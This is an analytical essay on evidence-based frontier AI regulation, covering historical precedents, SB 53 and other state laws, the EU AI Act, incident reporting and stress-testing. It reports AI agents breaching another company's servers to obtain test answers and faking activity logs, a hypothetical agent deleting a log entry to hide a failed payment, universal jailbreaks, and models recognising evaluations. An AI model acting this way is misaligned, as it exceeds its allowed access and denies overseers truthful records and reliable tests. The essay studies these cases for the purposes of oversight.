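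In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals, including one that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, the goal allows five in ten million. The commission set this goal almost three decades after the first American commercial plant opened, and used it to guide decisions but did not make it a condition of each licence. In that time, the cost of safety equipment was one of several reasons that power companies stopped ordering reactors. Many burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has.

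### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and killed more than 100 people. No law had required it to test the product for safety. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The law did not specify which harms companies should look for.

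This openness proved useful in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data poor and kept asking for more, including evidence about nerve damage. While she waited, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children abroad. A general duty to supply good evidence protected most American families from a harm the FDA had not foreseen, but only because people in other countries were already taking the drug. The law still allowed the company to send samples to more than 1,000 American doctors as part of its testing.

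In 1962, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked, and to follow rules for testing on people. Under the regulations that followed, a company first tries a drug on a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally on a larger group, often thousands. This resembles the revisable cap on scale that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because the number of people at risk grows only as evidence comes in.

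The law had large benefits and drawbacks. The FDA reviewed medicines it had allowed between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. Other researchers dispute how much of this decline the law caused, because it began before the law passed and also occurred in other countries. Patients who died waiting for a good drug are also much harder to count than patients poisoned by a bad one.

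### Furniture flammability

From 1975, California's Technical Bulletin 117 required the foam inside upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Officials understood that burning furniture was dangerous, but not what manufacturers would do to pass the test. The cheapest method was to add flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. Most manufacturers did not want to make separate products for California, so the chemicals spread across the country. Dickinson and Frazier say people understood the harm to health only later. The chemicals escaped into household dust, and researchers found them in blood and breast milk and linked some of them to developmental harm in children.

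The fire protection was doubtful too. In a real fire the cover usually burns first, so the flame that reaches the foam is much larger than the one in the test. Many deadly furniture fires also start with a smouldering cigarette rather than an open flame. In 2013 California replaced the standard with a smoulder test for covers and other materials, which manufacturers can pass without chemicals. A later federal law applied the new test nationwide.

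Critics of early regulation can fairly cite this case, but it doesn't show that a legislature should leave the details to an agency. A state agency wrote the original standard and could replace it without a new statute, yet it took 38 years to do so. An early warning came in 1977, when federal regulators banned a related flame retardant from children's pyjamas because it might cause cancer. The California standard also let manufacturers choose how to pass, as economists often advise, but this works well only if somebody checks whether the chosen method is safe.

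### Bank stress tests

In early 2009 nobody knew how much American banks would lose in the recession, and investors didn't trust the banks' own figures. Officials estimated how much the 19 largest banks would lose if the recession was deeper than forecasters expected, and checked whether each had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They told ten banks to raise a total of about $75 billion more. According to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), investors widely believed the results, partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

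The Federal Reserve has since repeated the tests every year with new scenarios. The large banks got through the recession of 2020, but the government also supported households and markets on a huge scale, so this is only weak evidence that the tests made the banks safe.

An older stress test had already failed. In 1992 Congress ordered one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American mortgages, and their regulator took almost a decade to design it. When the test came into force in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. The government took them over in September 2008, which eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

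Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the source of most of the losses. The regulator had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The scenario assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%.

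Frame and colleagues then examined whether better versions of the test would have given an earlier warning. Under the original model, the companies would not have needed more than the legal minimum capital for these mortgages until the third quarter of 2008, when they collapsed. Regular updating would have produced the warning by the end of 2007, and also adding information such as borrowers' credit scores would have produced it by the second quarter of that year. If the test had also used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, the shortfall would have been clear by the end of 2006.

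Even this improved test covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so no test of the 2005 portfolio could have included them. Policymakers had considered adding future business but decided that any assumptions about it would be too speculative.

The regulator had legal and political reasons to leave the model alone. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the test, and to invite public comment on changes. Publishing these details let the companies plan and investors check the calculations, but it also let the companies take risks that the model measured badly. The companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled the regulator's budget, and Frame and colleagues suspect that the regulator's staff were reluctant to make changes that might hurt the companies.

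Writing new stress-test scenarios each year is not enough if officials keep imagining the same kind of crisis. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 was a severe recession with short-term interest rates near zero. That year it raised rates sharply to fight inflation, which cut the value of the long-term bonds that Silicon Valley Bank had bought with its customers' deposits. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. A scenario with rising rates would not alone have saved it, because the Federal Reserve's rules did not require the bank to take its first stress test until 2024. But rising rates are an ordinary danger for banks, and officials already knew enough to include them.

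### The California report's comparisons

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice on frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), draws on different precedents, starting with the internet, which was designed for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security long before, but officials dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, securing its foundations had become expensive. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma, except that some experts did foresee the problem.

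In the other two main cases, companies knew more about the risks than the public did. Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, and ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They conclude that governments should act while a technology is still easy to shape, require companies to disclose what they know about risks, and have outsiders check those disclosures.

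Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements are three success stories. American regulators re-evaluate pesticides as science advances and grant exemptions in emergencies. Building codes became detailed through long trial and error, and they have not stopped builders from putting up houses. Seat belts save about 8,900 American lives a year without making cars less useful, though the federal government did not require them in new cars until almost a decade after Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959.

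These cases support disclosure and outside checks more strongly than they support early limits on a technology. In the tobacco and energy cases, someone had good evidence and kept it from the public. Frontier AI developers may also be hiding some things, but on many questions they don't know the answer either. Seat belts are a weak precedent for regulating before the risks are understood, because engineers understood crashes before the government required belts.

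Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge other differences. A state can inspect buildings and pesticides within its borders, but software crosses borders easily. A person can also reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but nobody can opt out of the effects of widespread AI on society. They also think society has a fraction of the time it spent debating seat belts.

### Where the analogies fail

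A pill sold ten years after its trial contains the same molecule, and a reactor may run for 40 years or more on much the same design. Regulators can therefore spend years collecting evidence and still use it. A developer, however, may replace a frontier model within months. Drugs and reactors also have defined uses, so testers know what success and failure look like. They can count heart attacks among patients who take a new heart drug, or measure the temperature of a reactor core. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of defined uses. These differences limit how much anyone can infer from medicine about proposals to license AI the same way.

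The comparison favours AI in one respect. Testers can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, at little risk if the containment holds, whereas nobody could melt down thousands of reactors or give an untested drug to thousands of volunteers.

Recombinant DNA is a closer match to AI, since it was a general technique that advanced quickly and had no record of accidents. But most scientists used the same weakened strain of bacteria, so each safe experiment gave them evidence about the next. Successive AI models have less in common, and a more capable one may fail in ways an earlier one could not. Unlike bacteria, banks and mortgage companies can also change their behaviour because they are being tested, which makes the Fannie Mae test a useful warning about AI developers who know exactly how a regulator will measure their models.

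### Judging a rule by its ending

People remember Asilomar as an overreaction or a triumph of caution largely because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argued that a fair judgement of the conference must exclude both the scientific benefits that followed and the absence of accidents, because nobody there could have known about either. The same applies to cases that ended badly. Tobacco and climate change make early action look wise partly because the danger was real, and the danger appeared in every main case in the California report.

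A good decision can look wrong afterwards. In the two-period example with a 20% chance of danger and a harm of 100, restricting the technology first is better. Yet in four cases out of five the technology proves safe, and the restriction seems to have given up a benefit of 10 for nothing. Historians also write more about disasters and famous false alarms than about dull rules that worked, so nobody can calculate how often early regulation succeeds from well-known cases.

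A fairer test is how long officials took to change a rule once they had evidence against it, because that doesn't depend on whether the original fear was justified. NIH took about two years to revise its DNA guidelines after the need became clear. California took 36 years to replace its furniture standard after the warning about children's pyjamas, and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never updated its mortgage model. Even NIH could have been faster, and Fredrickson regretted that it had not written a revision procedure into the guidelines from the start.

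## Laws that collect evidence and laws that can be revised

The National Institutes of Health was able to relax its DNA guidelines because scientists kept producing evidence and officials eventually found a way to act on it. Legislators can plan for both by writing process rules that oblige AI developers to collect and share evidence, and by writing rules that officials can change quickly. Supporters of early regulation offer both kinds of rules in reply to the claim that the law must wait until people understand the risks.

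### Ignorance as a reason for process rules

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept part of that claim. They think poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but is a reason to go ahead with process rules. In food law, for example, a regulator who doesn't know whether an additive is harmful may reasonably hesitate to ban it, but the same doubt is a good reason to make manufacturers list it on the label, so that researchers can find out who has eaten it.

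The companies that AI regulation would burden have most of the relevant evidence of harm. If no law makes them disclose it, a legislature that waits for strong evidence before regulating depends largely on those companies to get it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant released in February 2023, sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

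Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count how often a model insults a demographic group, and developers can train models not to do it. Subtler prejudice, such as the traits a model associates with different groups, is harder to detect and has persisted. A legislature that acts only on well-measured harms will deal with the insults first, even if the subtler prejudice does more damage. Failures without precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

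Industry money may affect which questions researchers ask. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reported that a large majority of the computer science professors it studied had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

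These biases can make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. A company may want to hide a danger, but it may also want investors to believe that its models are extraordinarily powerful. A researcher who finds a dramatic failure also gets more attention than one who finds nothing. Casper and colleagues say little about evidence that overstates the risk, but their conclusion still holds, because compulsory records would help correct mistakes in both directions.

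Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote three statements and ask readers to guess who made them: a doctor testifying to Congress about smoking in 1965, members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990. In all three, the speakers want better evidence before the government acts, and the statements are hard to tell apart. So a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic. But nobody collects quotations from people who doubted alarms that turned out to be false, and those people probably used much the same words.

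Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules that they think a legislature can adopt without knowing the dangers. A government could require developers to register frontier models, including ones they use only internally. It could make them commission outside risk assessments, record how much computing power they use and where, and document how they would shut a model down. By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, which was to have a government institute that studies AI risks.

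One less obvious goal of laws that collect evidence is to let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Without a legal duty to keep these records, companies have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's e-mail about a possible design flaw may later help someone suing the company. If the law requires companies to keep safety records, they can no longer protect themselves by not writing things down.

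### How far the two sides disagree

Casper and colleagues aim much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The article proposed four milestones. Researchers and policymakers would list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and work out which policies suit which circumstances.

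Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could tell when researchers had reached these milestones, and that a detailed catalogue of AI risks already existed. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. The 17 authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

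The dispute has since narrowed. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, July 2025), Bommasani and a slightly larger group wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. In that year's California report, Bommasani and colleagues also counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, so a government following their advice can act before harm is observed.

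Both sides therefore support most of the same process rules. They differ in how reluctant they are to adopt substantive rules, and neither specifies how much evidence would justify a ban.

Cost is the most common objection to the rules they agree on. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things, such as risk assessments. The rules therefore add little cost for those companies, and mostly make the promises harder to abandon and the results easier to compare. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The same institute published Howell's sceptical work on AI regulation, so support for disclosure extends beyond people who want strict limits.

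### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described its measures as "evidence-generating transparency". Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish any important change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets no standard for any of this. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

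California's law requires frontier developers of any size to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law also protects employees who manage AI risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on what has happened to their report.

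The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Even for the smallest company in that group, this is only 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The state has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost $1 million and a later one $3 million. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

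CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying different approaches to AI law. Because these three laws are so similar, comparing them will mostly show whether audits and shorter deadlines help. Even that may be hard to see, because the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard, and a developer's preparation for an Illinois audit also benefits California.

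### What SB 53 produced in its first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of how to carry out laws like SB 53. It presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. California trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check their claims. The study calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

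The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all released fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. California can't be credited with all of the improvement, because developers also faced the European deadlines.

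Incident reporting worked less well. In August a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
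- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The breach injured nobody, which rules out the first and third. The fourth seems closest, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Breaching another company's servers to find the answers to a hacking test falls far short of those thresholds.

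Casper and colleagues describe their process rules as "risk-agnostic", meaning that legislators can write them without knowing the risks. This is true of a duty to register a model but only partly true of a duty to report incidents, because somebody has to define an incident, and California's definition reflects what legislators feared in 2025. Not knowing the risks caused less trouble than it would have in a ban, but it still left a gap in the definition.

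People learned about the breach from OpenAI and the outside investigators it chose to admit. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, as saying that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains "an open question". A state with the power to demand records could have tried to answer that question.

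Legislators can't easily tell whether companies obey the law either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

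The public sees even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests (statute text, Counsel Stack). The governor and legislators may receive them, possibly with parts blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year, starting in 2027. Keeping some details secret makes sense, because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. But a total such as "three loss-of-control incidents" gives outside researchers almost nothing to study.

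### Do reporting duties grow into stricter rules?

Companies may fear that a reporting duty will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that it can, but reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the reported information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

California's rules are growing. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about AI auditing and to recommend further measures. Moses explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that one law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither obliges developers to have an audit. The November recommendations went much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even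 stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that in December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, which would be more useful.

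California went from requiring paperwork to considering shutdown powers in little more than a year, but legislators would probably have made similar proposals without SB 53. Several of the ideas had already appeared in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the evidence that changed people's minds came mostly from the companies' own disclosures, not from reports under SB 53. Supporters therefore can't yet claim that SB 53 produced the evidence for better rules, which was its main purpose.

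### Finding unknown failures through incident reports

Testing before release cannot cover every use that customers will find for a general-purpose model. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend the kind of reporting system that governments already use for medicines and transport. A public body collects accounts of harm and near misses in a common format from developers, users and others, and looks for patterns. The system's designers must decide which events to include, what each report should contain, who must file it and how quickly, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply.

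The system can reveal a new failure mode because it brings scattered cases together. Suppose three companies each see an AI agent edit its own activity log once. Each may dismiss it as a fluke, but an official who reads all three reports will probably suspect a shared cause.

With enough reports, officials can also use statistics to spot problems. Drug regulators compare the share of reports about one medicine that mention a given side effect with the share for all other medicines. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one AI model mention altered logs, against 20 of 4,000 about other models. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the complaint is six times as common among reports about the first model, and somebody should investigate. Officials can't work out from this ratio how often the failure happens, because they don't know how many people used each model without trouble. Somebody also has to recognise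 altered logs as a category before software can count them, so each report needs a written account as well as boxes to tick.

The American vaccine RotaShield shows what reports can add to trials. Among about 10,000 infants who received it in trials, five developed a bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. Once doctors were using the vaccine widely, a national reporting system received reports of 15 such cases in about ten months, and officials suspended its use in July 1999. The reports did not prove that the vaccine was to blame, but they gave researchers a specific risk to study, and later research confirmed the link.

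A law that requires companies to report everything can produce more reports than officials can investigate. Suppose officials can investigate 200 reports a year. A narrow rule brings in 10 reports, five of which describe a new failure mode, and officials find all five. A broad rule brings in 5,000 reports, 50 of which describe a new failure mode. If officials choose 200 of them at random, they will find about two. The broad rule is better only if officials have more staff or a good way to sort the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

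They therefore recommend requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, and keeping other reports voluntary. California did something close to the first part, and the result shows how much depends on the definition of "severe". Legislators could define reportable events by what the model did instead of how many people it hurt. A rule might cover any case in which a model leaves its test environment, enters another organisation's computers without permission or tampers with its own records. Such events should still be rare enough for officials to investigate each one, and can give warning before anyone gets hurt.

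People need a reason to take part in voluntary reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in American aviation, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. NASA removes names and publishes many of the accounts. A similar system for frontier AI would protect companies less well, because there are so few that a detailed account would often reveal which one was involved. It might work better for their customers, who are far more numerous and often see failures first.

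### From principles to rules

Reports are of little use unless somebody can change the rules in response. The 2024 paper *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting mostly with high-level principles and expects regulation to become more specific over time. It treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum, along which requirements can move at different speeds.

A regulator that wants developers to test whether their AI models could help someone make biological weapons might begin by requiring them to test "adequately", read how each of them does so, and publish guidance on the better methods. Once results show that one method reliably detects the danger, the regulator can make it compulsory. A specific rule gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can become outdated, and it may encourage companies to do only what it requires instead of looking for problems it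 doesn't mention.

The approach assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but also that their incentives are not aligned with the public interest. A regulator who believes both has to let the companies lead while watching them closely. With SB 53, California let them lead but did little to watch them. Newsom's proposal for state standards moves towards rules, but not because safety practices have matured. By the paper's reasoning, compulsory outside oversight is more urgent, because a detailed standard written now might entrench practices that don't work.

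### How the EU can revise its AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides several ways to revise its rules. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for general-purpose models through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to keep relying on computing power. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of flexibility because a government may have to replace a measurement rather than adjust its threshold.

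California's procedure is weaker. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only advise the Legislature. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition can be too broad or too narrow. California may recognise such a mistake but be slow to correct it, because that requires a bill. The European procedure is faster, but it lets officials decide which companies have duties. Elected bodies' power to object is a reasonable safeguard if they have staff who understand the change.

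The Commission can also use delegated acts to amend the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A new entry must fall within an area the Act already names and be at least as risky as an existing entry. This lets the Commission deal quickly with a new danger in recruitment, but a danger in an area the Act doesn't name still requires a new law, as does any new ban.

The Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with help from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months after the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

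Technical standards do a similar job for high-risk systems. European standards bodies write them, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. Engineers can therefore update a testing method without amending the Act. But companies and regulators may be left waiting for unfinished standards.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but most were still unfinished at the end of that year. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but the Commission proposed one in November.

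Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with a final date in case that never happened. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and agreed on fixed dates. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

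The missing standards were a problem because companies would have had to comply without knowing what regulators expected. This was evidence that companies weren't ready, but nobody had discovered that systems such as recruitment software were safer than legislators had thought. Business leaders had also pressed hard for a delay, and the Commission changed its position within five months.

The two explanations are hard to separate, but they imply different kinds of delay. If missing standards were the only reason for the delay, it would end soon after the standards appeared. The Commission's conditional start would have worked roughly that way. The fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the duties will begin on those dates whether the standards arrive early or late.

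The EU postponed rules for AI used in hiring and credit, where researchers have documented harm for years, but went ahead with rules for general-purpose models, which are the least understood systems. The duties for those models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If the EU had delayed rules because it didn't understand the risks, it would have postponed the general-purpose rules instead. More likely, it delayed the high-risk rules, which cover hiring and credit, because they affect thousands of companies and depended on unfinished standards, while the general-purpose rules affect few companies and had a finished code of practice.

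The negotiators tightened the Act in one respect, by adding a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Users of xAI's Grok had produced such images on a large scale that winter, and the ban followed this evidence of harm within a few months. The same amendment also contains a delay that was partly a response to pressure. Both kinds of change are more likely when officials can easily revise a law.

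### Expiry dates and duties to review

Legislators can also schedule revision in advance, with a sunset clause or with a duty to review, which only requires officials to examine the law and report on it. The EU chose reviews for its AI Act, so the Act continues unchanged if legislators ignore the findings. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

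The better choice depends on what happens when a legislature fails to act. Under a review, a bad rule survives. Under a sunset clause, a good rule disappears. Suppose a rule will turn out to be good with probability *g*, in which case keeping it is worth *V*, and otherwise keeping it costs *H*. The legislature will make the right decision with probability *p* and do nothing the rest of the time. A review then beats a sunset clause by

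(1 − *p*) × [*gV* − (1 − *g*)*H*].

If *V* and *H* are both 10, *p* is 60%, and the rule has a 70% chance of being good, a review is better than a sunset clause by 0.4 × (7 − 3) = 1.6. If the chance is 30%, the sunset clause is better by the same amount.

Gridlock makes the choice between a sunset clause and a review more important, but which is better depends only on how valuable the rule would be if kept permanently, judging by present evidence. A sunset clause therefore suits a rule that legislators think is worth trying but would reject if it had to be permanent, such as a cap on test scores. A review suits a rule that is probably good whatever happens, such as a duty to report incidents.

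The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after enactment, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. The draft would also create federal requirements for frontier models. These include compulsory assessments by independent third parties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws.

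All three state laws let developers satisfy certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Those clauses displace a state duty only where a comparable federal one exists, whereas the draft would remove states' power to respond to a new failure even where federal law did not cover it. States would regain that power automatically after three years, but that is a long time in this field. Bauer-Kahan proposed to overhaul SB 53 about 14 months after Newsom signed it.

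## The case for repeated stress-testing, and its limits

Incident reports usually reach a regulator after something has gone wrong. Stress-testing is an attempt to find failures earlier. Testers put a model under hostile or extreme conditions, the developer fixes whatever fails, and the testers try again. Nobody has to know the model's limits beforehand, because the tests are meant to find them.

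### One cycle of testing

Stress-testing differs from benchmarking and auditing. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of known tasks. An audit checks whether a company has followed a law, a standard or its own policy, so a company with careful procedures could pass an audit and still have a dangerous model. Red-teaming is one way to stress-test a model. Testers can also give the model broken tools, contradictory instructions or a deadline it can't meet.

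Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to process payments. The testers first name an outcome they fear, such as the agent hiding a mistake from its supervisors. They set up situations in which hiding a mistake would help the agent finish its job, vary the wording and the tools, and run each version many times. In 12 of 2,000 runs, the agent deletes the log entry for a failed payment. The developer retrains the model and removes its permission to edit the log. The testers then repeat the original runs and add new ones that the developer has not seen. The regulator adds these tests to the set that every later model must pass.

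Parts of this cycle already exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long AISI's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The red-teamers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and several hours is a small obstacle to a skilled attacker, who can share a universal jailbreak with others. Still, the increase is real progress that a legislature could hardly have achieved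 by setting a numerical requirement in law.

People who want oversight to rest on testing instead of fixed limits cite results like this. They argue that testing finds failures before they do harm, and that regulators can turn each finding into a requirement. They add that testers can repeat the cycle for every new model, so the requirements keep pace with the technology.

### Test awareness

A test is informative only if the model behaves roughly as it would in real use. This is becoming less safe to assume, because models increasingly recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

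A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic looked for cases in which the suspicion made a difference. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

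Without that estimate, an improving score can be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.9%. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates but recognises 99% of tests, they will measure about 1.1%, a fall of more than 40% that makes users no safer.

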